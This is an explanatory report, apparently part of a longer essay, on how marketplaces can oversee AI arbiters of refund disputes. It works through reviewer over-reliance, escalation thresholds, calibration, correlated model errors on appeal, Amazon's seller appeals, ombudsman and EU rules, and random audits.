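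The researchers trained 66 law students and gave them up to ten minutes per case. In half the reviews, students saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file. With this help, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

The table shows accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

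| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI improved the students' accuracy much more than they improved its accuracy. On the other three requirements, the students also added one or two points. A court may still want a person to decide, but on this evidence it should expect only a small gain in accuracy over the AI alone. Worledge and colleagues did not find that gain statistically significant, though experienced court staff might do better than the students.

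Quotations from the file probably helped. Earlier experiments found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that people could verify reduced this effect. The employee can check a statement such as "B2 shows fungus at 0:14", whereas a fluent paragraph about the evidence as a whole may only make the draft more persuasive.

Judges who see an algorithm's score seem harder to sway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, found that risk scores changed judges' decisions modestly at most, with no sign of over-reliance. One study it cites found that the scores' influence declined over time. This is real counter-evidence, but a judge who sees a score still has to write the reasons. A complete draft already includes them, which makes agreement the easier choice.

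Training can also change which tasks people give to AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with specific training, the assistant with general training, or no assistant. A district with median exposure to judges who had both the assistant and the specific training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly, but they are only a rough measure of quality because cost also affects whether people appeal. The specific training led judges to use the assistant more for editing and summarising and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. By his own account, the Quebec arbitrator went wrong when he asked AI an open-ended legal question.

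### Forming a view first

An employee who reads the draft ruling "refund the buyer" before opening the photographs may see fungus in them because they expect to. A platform could hide the draft until the employee has recorded an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with written reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the draft, a manageable workload, and audits of cases where the reviewer agreed.

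Recording the employee's first answer also makes it possible to measure over-reliance. If the employee agrees with the draft, the signature alone doesn't show whether they thought independently. Researchers count how often people abandon their own first answer for the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction".

There is little direct evidence from legal work, and it is mixed. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial in which four University of Minnesota law professors compared about 100 law students who used AI from the start with students who used it only as a final editor. Students who started with AI did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that some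 students weakened strong analyses by adding the AI's revisions. A reviewer's first view is therefore little protection if the reviewer can quietly rewrite it after seeing the AI's draft. The platform should lock that view and send any disagreement with the draft to a second person.

For difficult cases, there is better evidence for withholding the AI's verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right. It did not help meaningfully when the model was wrong, and people then adopted a wrong answer from the model more than half the time. The same imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

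*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern in fact-checking, again on items where the model was unsure. When the model was right, showing people only the evidence it had gathered, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An employee who receives the camera case should therefore see the video, the repair shop's report, the clause and questions such as "Does the serial number match?", but not the proposed refund.

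### Planted errors

A platform can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in some drafts, such as a citation to a clause that does not exist or a buyer's photograph attributed to the seller. Software has to stop these drafts from taking effect if the reviewer misses the error.

If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35–65%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because reviewers can easily spot an invented clause but may miss a misreading of "works perfectly". *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted defects can overstate how many natural ones reviewers would find.

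It also tested what happens when reviewers, in this case AI systems, trust the drafter too much. When the true error rate was 30% but the reviewers were told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the documents still contained a wrong figure. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure remained. Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the error every time they opened a line that exposed it. If people behave similarly, a platform should track whether employees open the evidence as well as how often they change the draft, and be careful about telling them that the AI is 98% accurate.

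Such checks are needed even when the employee reviewing a ruling feels confident in it. The Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* describes three preregistered experiments in which AI advice made people more confident even when it was wrong. An employee's confidence in a ruling may therefore come from having read the AI's draft.

### Reviewing every case or only some

The table compares these designs using invented figures for 1,000 claims with 80 wrong drafts. A simple sign-off costs $12 and catches half the errors. A review in which the employee forms a view first costs $20 and catches 70%. In both, employees wrongly change 1% of correct drafts. In the last row, the platform picks the 200 riskiest cases, which contain 56 of the 80 wrong drafts.

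| Design | Wrong rulings | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | $0 |
| Sign-off on every draft | 49 | $12,000 |
| Own view first, every case | 33 | $20,000 |
| Own view first, 200 selected cases | 42 | $4,000 |

Carefully reviewing a fifth of the cases leaves fewer errors than quickly looking at all of them, and costs a third as much. This result depends on the platform selecting the right cases. If it chose 200 at random, they would contain only about 16 wrong drafts, and about 71 wrong rulings would remain.

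### When to send a case to a person

Escalation means passing a case to a human decider before any ruling issues. Let p be the probability that the AI's ruling is right, L the cost of a wrong ruling and c the cost of human review. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the person would correct every mistake, review is worth paying for when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

If a wrong ruling costs L = $150 and human review costs c = $12, the threshold for review is 1 − 12/150 = 0.92. When the AI has a 90% chance of being right, the expected loss is $15, so the platform should pay $12 for a person to review the case. At 95%, the expected loss is $7.50, so the platform should not pay for review.

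Real reviewers miss errors and spoil good rulings. Allowing for both changes the condition to

L[d(1 − p) − sp] > c.

If reviewers catch half the errors and spoil 1% of good rulings, the threshold falls to about 0.82. Poor review thus justifies escalating fewer cases, but a platform in that position would do better to improve the review.

### Confidence that means something

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that when the arbiter gives rulings a 90% chance of being right, about 90% of them are right. A model's statement that it is "95% confident" is also generated text and may not be calibrated. Running the same case repeatedly does not solve the problem either, because a model that misreads the guarantee can make the same mistake 20 times.

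Suppose the arbiter reports 95% confidence in 1,000 rulings, but a blind panel finds that only 85% of such rulings are right. The platform would leave them all unreviewed, at an expected loss of $22.50 each. Paying $12 per case for a reviewer who caught every error would have saved $10.50 per case, or $10,500 in total.

To calibrate the scores, the platform can group past rulings by reported confidence, have the panel decide a random sample from each group, and replace the reported confidence with the measured accuracy. It should do this separately for rulings for buyers and rulings for sellers. An arbiter that is right in 98% of its rulings for sellers and 82% of those for buyers could look well calibrated at 90% overall, and the platform would escalate the wrong cases. The platform needs to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the model or prompt.

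Agreement among simulated jurors is one possible signal, but even a unanimous vote may not meet the 0.92 threshold. CyberJurors' 0–17 votes matched the human verdict 87.9% of the time, so if the human verdicts were correct, those rulings would go to a person.

### What a wrong ruling costs

The choice of L determines which cases a human reviews. If the marketplace counts only the $30 of future business it expects to lose from a disappointed buyer, the threshold drops to 0.60, and almost no case reaches a person. If it counts the full $400 that a wrong ruling costs the losing party, the threshold rises to 0.97. A platform that sets L by its own losses lets its interest shape the procedure, even if it leaves the arbiter's prompt unchanged.

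Losing the same $400 may also merely annoy one buyer but leave another unable to pay rent or replace a camera they need for paid work. The platform usually cannot tell how much the money matters to someone, and asking for proof of hardship would be intrusive. It could instead let either party briefly explain why the case needs human review, and accept a limited number of these requests without investigating them.

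Under the formula, very small claims never qualify for review. If L is $3, a $12 review costs more than it could save, even when the AI's ruling is no better than a guess. But a fruit seller with 1,000 such claims could lose $3,000 to one repeated mistake. The platform should group similar small claims and have a person review a sample, which spreads the cost over all the rulings the review might correct.

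### Where the law requires a person

Article 22 of the GDPR is the rule most likely to apply to the camera dispute. It gives individuals a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

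The article does not exempt a platform's internal claims process. As with the right to an explanation, the open questions are whether a refund ruling has a significant enough effect to be covered and whether a human signature takes it outside the article. European regulators say in their guidance that token involvement is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A marketplace would also struggle to show that full automation is "necessary" if its staff decide similar claims.

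Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems include those that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and those used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Act's introductory text limits the latter to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override them and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

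These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027. An AI that drafts binding awards clearly falls within the category, but it is unclear whether a marketplace's internal process does. The marketplace could call the process customer service under its own guarantee, while a buyer could argue that a company resolves a dispute when it hears two parties and moves money between them. The buyer's reading fits the purpose better, but the Act does not define alternative dispute resolution, so a marketplace cannot be sure.

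The revised EU directive on consumer ADR, adopted in late 2025, lets parties ask for a human to review an outcome that an approved dispute body reached by automated means. National rules under the directive will apply from 2028. The directive covers disputes between consumers and traders before approved bodies and excludes complaint systems that a trader runs itself, so it would normally not cover the marketplace's own process. It also would not cover a dispute over a camera sold by one private individual to another.

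French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, as Mayer Brown notes. American federal law does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human. In England, a party could challenge an award if the arbitrator introduced invented authorities without letting the parties address them, but would also have to show substantial injustice.

In 2025 the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, issued a guideline on the use of AI. Under it, arbitrators may use AI but should not let it make their decisions. They remain responsible for the award, and the guideline encourages them to consult the parties about the tools they use. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires independent judgment, verification against trusted sources and disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government.

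These arbitration rules do not ordinarily apply to a marketplace's claims process, because the buyer and seller have not agreed to arbitrate and no arbitrator issues an award. The terms of service might require arbitration later, and the rules would then apply. Until then, a buyer outside Europe may have no right to human review beyond what the marketplace offers.

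## Appeals and outside oversight

Suppose the camera seller loses, and the ruling gives them until 24 March to ask for a review. The seller then finds a photograph from the day of posting that shows the lens held against a lamp, with no fungus visible.

An appeal can bring in new evidence (such as the photograph), a different decider, or a decider with different incentives. A seller who thinks the arbiter misread the guarantee needs someone else to read it, and a seller who suspects the marketplace of favouring buyers needs a decider the marketplace does not control. If an appeal changes none of these, the result may still differ by chance, but there is no reason to trust the second ruling more than the first.

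*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists ways appeals fail even where they formally exist, including reviewers who have no stated criteria and forums that cannot grant a remedy. A marketplace has the first problem if it invites the seller to "tell us why you disagree" without saying what would change the ruling.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that new evidence is the clearest reason to overturn an automated decision. An automated system decides from a fixed set of inputs, while a person can consider a relevant fact that no form asked for. An appeal form should therefore let a seller attach a new photograph, and the buyer should have a chance to answer it. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review refund and claim requests and found that a bare request to reconsider changed fewer than 2% of denials.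 They advise companies to verify new evidence before adding it to the record.

The platform also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the standard for starting a review from the standard for overturning the decision. The photograph easily justifies a review because, if genuine, it would undermine the main finding. To overturn the refund, the appeal decider would have to be satisfied that the photograph shows this lens on that date. Using the higher standard for both would turn away people who need the review to obtain their proof, such as a seller who wants the carrier's records.

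### Asking the same model, or another one

The cheapest appeal sends the file back to the same model. Let e be the share of rulings that each decider gets wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. When the first ruling is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is

e + ρ(1 − e).

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly, at a setting that lets their verdicts vary. The correlation between a model's errors on different runs was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. If 8% of rulings are wrong, a second run of the same model would repeat at least 94% of the mistakes for Qwen3 and around 70% for MiniMax.

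Asking the model to check the ruling rather than decide the case again may help a little. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models miss errors in their own output that they catch when the errors come from elsewhere, so the platform should present the ruling as someone else's work. But models are better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese criminal judgments with planted errors. GPT-5.1 correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error 86.4% of the time, but it corrected wrong charges only 50.9% of the time. Qwen3-Max was the best at correcting charges, at 74.1%. A model might therefore be useful for flagging doubtful rulings for a person to decide.

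An appeal to another company's model may repeat the first model's mistakes, just as Internet Court's validators may share one another's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement followed from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

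A standard formula converts the average correlation among k deciders into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, are worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6, which limits what a system like GenLayer's can gain from larger panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found the same tendency, so as models improve, a second opinion from another model may become less independent.

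Here is what these correlations would mean for an appeal if each decider were wrong 8% of the time.

| Who hears the appeal | ρ | Wrong rulings that the appeal repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A decider with unrelated errors | 0 | 8% |
| Another model, at Hossain and colleagues' average | 0.21 | 27% |
| Another model, at Kohli's average | 0.39 | 44% |
| The same MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 69–73% |
| The same Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 94–97% |

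The correlations come from other tasks, so the percentages are only illustrations. Studies of tasks closer to disputes also found that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found that using an auditor from another model family in a fact-checking system did not make the findings more independent. Models from two families gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

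Confident mistakes may be especially hard to correct this way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated another model's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50%. These errors are also the least likely to be escalated before a ruling, because the arbiter reports high confidence.

Some evidence supports using a second model for review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026)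 shows that the subject matters. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed together 5.2% of the time. On 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right, though this would help an appeal only if somebody could tell which answer was right.

A second model is therefore a reasonable, inexpensive way to filter appeals, but a poor choice to make the final decision, particularly when a party complains that the first model misunderstood something. People make shared mistakes too, but the human annotators in Kohli's study were considerably more independent of one another than the models were.

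### Amazon's seller appeals

Amazon already uses AI in appeals that a human reviewer has refused. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, February 2026) describes a system for sellers who challenge the company's sanctions. Li and Huang work at Amazon. After a first reviewer, called the Maker, rejects an appeal, a second, called the Checker, re-examines it and can reinstate the seller. The AI tries to reach the same decision as the Checker, using the file that the Maker had.

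According to Du and colleagues, Checkers often overturn a rejection because they check something the Maker did not, such as a supplier database or a transaction log, rather than because they reason better about the same documents. Successful appeals in the test cases averaged 4.9 verification steps, and unsuccessful ones averaged 2.0. A model that reads only the Maker's file lacks the facts that changed the Checker's mind, and may invent a plausible reason instead, such as "the supplier documentation appears authentic".

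To prevent this, the system breaks each decision into four layers. The camera column covers a hypothetical case in which the marketplace has suspended the seller for a misleading listing.

| Layer | At Amazon | In the camera case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An invoice from a supplier | The photograph of the clean lens |
| Verification action | Look up the supplier in a registry | Match the serial number and check the original file |
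| Factor | The supplier relationship is confirmed | The lens was clean when posted |
| Decision | Reinstate the seller | Lift the suspension |

The work then goes as follows:

1. An LLM converts past cases into these chains, one for the Maker and one for the Checker, and marks the factors on which they disagreed. Ordinary software rejects incomplete chains, such as a factor with no verification behind it.
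2. For a new appeal, the system sets out the Maker's reasons for rejecting it.
3. It retrieves 20 similar past cases and narrows them to five.
4. It works out from those cases which checks a Checker would make.
5. It searches the new file for evidence to support each check.
6. It reinstates the seller, rejects the appeal or, if a critical check has no evidence behind it, requests more information.

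The request specifies the missing evidence, such as the original purchase invoice. This option matters because models without it tend to pick a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. On claims where the evidence conflicted, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side.

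Added evidence helped a seller win an appeal at Amazon, which had sanctioned the seller after a customer complained about food three months past its expiry date. Over 107 days, the file grew from two facts to 13, including purchase orders, a warehouse inspection and confirmation from the supplier. The complaint turned out to be one defect in more than 4,500 transactions.

In the main results, a plain LLM agreed with the Checkers in 17 of 24 test cases (70.8%), a version that could request more information in 21 (87.5%), and the full system in 23 (95.8%). The full system therefore beat the version that could request more information by two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. An appendix gives the test set as 27 cases, and the scores for versions that only retrieved past cases are possible with 27 cases but not with 24, so the comparisons may not all cover the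 same appeals. Checkers had reinstated the seller in 19 of the 27 cases, so a rule of always reinstating would have scored 70%, about the same as the plain LLM.

The scoring also helped the versions that could request more information. A request counted as agreement if the Checker had settled the case with information from an internal tool and the file lacked that information. This is a sensible way to reward caution, but part of the rise from 70.8% to 87.5% may come from cases the system did not decide.

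The system has run on live appeals since 17 January 2026. For the first 136, Du and colleagues report 96.3% agreement with Checkers in their summary and 97.1% in their detailed results, a difference of one case. They stress that the system never reinstated a seller whom the Checker kept blocked, but with only 47 reinstatements, the true rate of such mistakes could still be about 6%. They attribute the disagreements to checks that needed internal tools. The detailed results imply that the system asked for more information in three cases where the Checker had rejected the appeal, and rejected one seller whom the Checker reinstated. Wrongful rejection is the more harmful mistake for sellers, although Amazon has more reason to fear wrongful reinstatement.

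All these figures measure agreement with Amazon's own staff in disputes between Amazon and a seller. Amazon imposed the sanction and employed both the Maker who upheld it and the Checker whose answer counted as correct. If Checkers are too strict with small sellers, a system that agrees with them 97% of the time is too strict as well. The design is good at bringing in new evidence, and its request for missing proof is worth copying, but it doesn't change Amazon's incentives.

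### eBay and the ombudsman

A seller who wants someone outside the marketplace to decide a case may find that nobody has the power to hear it. Two decisions by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial businesses, show how this happens.

In the first, a seller identified as Miss C sold an item on eBay, and the buyer claimed under eBay's money back guarantee. Miss C was told she had a strong case. eBay then found for the buyer and took the refund from Miss C's balance, and she never got the item back. She was told she could appeal, though not online, and later that she could not appeal at all.

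The ombudsman accepted that Miss C had lost both the item and the money, but could not examine why. eBay divides its UK business between a regulated payments company, eBay Commerce UK, and the marketplace, which financial regulation does not cover. The marketplace had run the guarantee, decided the claim and given the misleading advice. The ombudsman could review only what the payments company did, which was to hold Miss C's money during the claim. The company's terms allowed the hold and it was reasonable, so the ombudsman did not uphold her complaint. She had until 14 April 2026 to accept or reject the decision.

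In the other case, the Financial Ombudsman Service considered a complaint from Mr B, whose buyer had used an item for several weeks before reporting problems. The buyer disputed the payment through his own payment provider, which decided in his favour. Mr B got the item back but said it was in poor condition and missing a cable. Debt collectors pursued Mr B for the refund. The ombudsman found that eBay Commerce had followed its terms, invited Mr B's evidence and passed it on. The buyer's payment provider was responsible for deciding whether the item was faulty, and nobody could establish what either side had put in the parcel.

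The ombudsman is independent of eBay, so both sellers had a decider with different incentives, but it had no authority over the ruling they were challenging. An appeal body that can review only the payment is little help to someone who disputes the reason for it. Before relying on an outside appeal, the camera seller should check which company decided the claim and whether the appeal body can order that company to pay.

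### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two routes of appeal, in addition to the statement of reasons required by Article 17. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to run a free internal complaints system that accepts complaints for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge a decision to remove or restrict content, suspend an account, or restrict earning money from content, if the platform acted on the ground that the content was illegal or broke its terms. Someone who reported content can also challenge a decision to leave it up. The platform must reverse a decision when the complaint shows that it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform cannot decide complaints by automated means alone.

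Article 21 lets the user take the same kinds of decision to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms must engage in good faith, but the result does not bind them, and the user can still go to court.

These articles change who decides and, to some extent, the incentives, but they don't cover most sale disputes. If the marketplace removes the camera listing as misleading or suspends the seller's account over it, the seller can use both routes. If it only orders a $400 refund, neither route is available, for the same reason that Article 17 doesn't apply. The buyer could report the listing as illegal and appeal if the marketplace left it up, but a successful appeal would remove the listing without returning the $400.

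The best figures on how this works come from Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under Article 21. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six social media platforms and none about marketplaces. About 12,400 were eligible, and it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
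| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but a default does not indicate whether the platform was right. In its first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, the Centre counted nearly 10,000 disputes, about 3,300 of them in scope. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) put the share overturned in that period at more than three-quarters, probably because it included defaults. The apparent fall to 59% therefore does not show that platforms improved.

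Account suspensions are the closest equivalent to a marketplace blocking a seller. More than 5,000 disputes about suspensions were eligible for review, but platforms supplied enough information for the Centre to review fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. Even after a successful review, the platform may not comply. Three campaign groups that report hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions, but the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform complied.

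An arbiter's appeal body should be able to do better on both counts. The marketplace could give it automatic access to the record, which already contains everything the arbiter saw, and agree in its terms to pay whatever the body orders.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed rulings that the appeal changes, so it depends on who appeals. Those three campaign groups won 68% of their reviewed cases. Without them, the Centre's overall rate would have been roughly 54%. At Europe's Unified Patent Court the rate is just over half, which EIP's *UPC appeals after three years* attributes partly to parties being less likely to appeal when the case against them is clear.

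Suppose an AI arbiter makes 10,000 rulings and 800 are wrong. If 10% of the people who wrongly lost file an appeal, along with 2% of the 9,200 who rightly lost, there are 80 appeals against wrong rulings and 184 against correct ones. An appeal body that makes no mistakes would overturn 80 of the 264 appealed rulings, or 30%. The other 720 wrong rulings would stand because nobody appealed them.

In general, if a is the share of wronged losers who appeal and b the share of other losers who do, the overturn rate is

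V = ae / [ae + b(1 − e)].

The marketplace can observe the overturn rate, V, but not the arbiter's error rate, e, or the shares of wrongly and correctly decided losers who appeal, a and b. An arbiter with twice as many errors could therefore produce the same numbers of appeals and reversals. If 1,600 rulings were wrong but only 5% of those losers appealed, along with about 2.2% of the others, the appeals body would again overturn 80 of 264. The overturn rate can also fall without any change in the arbiter. Adding a one-click appeal button might raise b to 5%, giving 460 unjustified appeals and lowering V from about 30% to 15%.

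A low number of appeals is just as ambiguous. For example, Chinese merchants seldom appealed refund rulings, but a marketplace could get equally few appeals by hiding its appeal form.

An appeal body that makes mistakes corrects fewer wrong rulings. If the marketplace sent the 264 appeals to a second model that was also wrong 8% of the time, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the second model would correct about 45 of the 80 wrong rulings and wrongly overturn about nine of the 184 right ones. With a correlation of 0.95, as in a rerun of the same model, it would correct only about four. The marketplace would then report an overturn rate below 2%, which would make the original rulings look very accurate.

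### What a random audit adds

An auditor who draws 500 of the 10,000 rulings at random avoids the problem, because nobody has chosen which cases to contest. About 40 of them should be wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points either way. The draw has to include small claims, cases where one side never replied, and rulings that nobody appealed. Breaking the results down costs precision. If 100 of the 500 rulings concern cameras, the margin for cameras alone is about 5 points.

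People should do the auditing, since another model might share the arbiter's errors and mark them as correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that AI judges share. Human auditors also make mistakes, which usually inflate the estimated error rate. If an auditor misjudges 3% of rulings at random, an arbiter with a true error rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of 10.5%. A second auditor should therefore check every ruling that the first calls wrong. The impartiality tests described earlier can use the same sample.

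The audit is for measuring errors, and by itself it would leave about 760 of the 800 wrong rulings in place. It can also show which mistakes have a common cause.

### Joining the parts

Suppose 12 of the 40 errors come from the arbiter treating "sold as seen" as if it cancelled the guarantee. That suggests about 240 such errors among the 10,000 rulings, though the true number could plausibly be between 140 and 410. The marketplace can search its records for rulings that mention the phrase and have people review them, whether or not anyone appealed. Reopening these cases helps buyers who believed the arbiter when it told them they had no claim.

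The table prices the whole arrangement for 10,000 rulings. The costs are invented, and the last column assumes that every reviewer is right.

| Part | Work | Cost | Additional wrong rulings corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to an independent person | 264 appeals at $30 | $7,920 | 80 |
| Random audit | 500 rulings at $20 | $10,000 | 36 |
| Published figures | Preparing and checking the counts | $2,000 | 0 |
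| Reopening similar cases | 600 rulings at $20 | $12,000 | 205 |

Together, the measures cost about $32,000, or $3.20 per ruling, and correct 321 of the 800 errors. The audit corrects 36 errors instead of 40 because appeals would already have caught about four. Reopening is the cheapest way to correct a wrong ruling, at about $59 each, but it isn't possible without the audit. If the errors had no common cause, there would be nothing to search for, and most would stand.

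The appeal should be free to the parties, with a cap on repeated appeals that present neither new evidence nor a stated error. The marketplace should hold the $400 until the deadline passes, and the appeal decider should be able to send the case back with a request for a specific document, as Amazon's system does. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the parties. With a 14-day appeal period, an honest winner waits two weeks for the money, which may be a hardship for a small seller.

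The published figures should include the number of appeals, the number of cases reopened, the reasons for overturning rulings, a separate count of any defaults, and the audit's estimate with its margin of error. Publishing these figures lets buyers compare marketplaces and makes it harder for a manager to present a low overturn rate as proof of accuracy, though it doesn't directly correct any rulings.

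The table omits the largest cost, which is repaying buyers. If each of the 205 reopened cases involves a refused refund of $400, the marketplace owes buyers $82,000, more than twice the cost of all the reviewing. It should pay this from its own funds, because it could not fairly collect the money from sellers who relied on the original rulings and spent it. A marketplace that expects such a bill has a reason not to look for causes shared by many wrong rulings. The outside body that appoints the auditor should therefore have the power to order an audit and reopen cases, with a time limit, perhaps a year, after which rulings are final.
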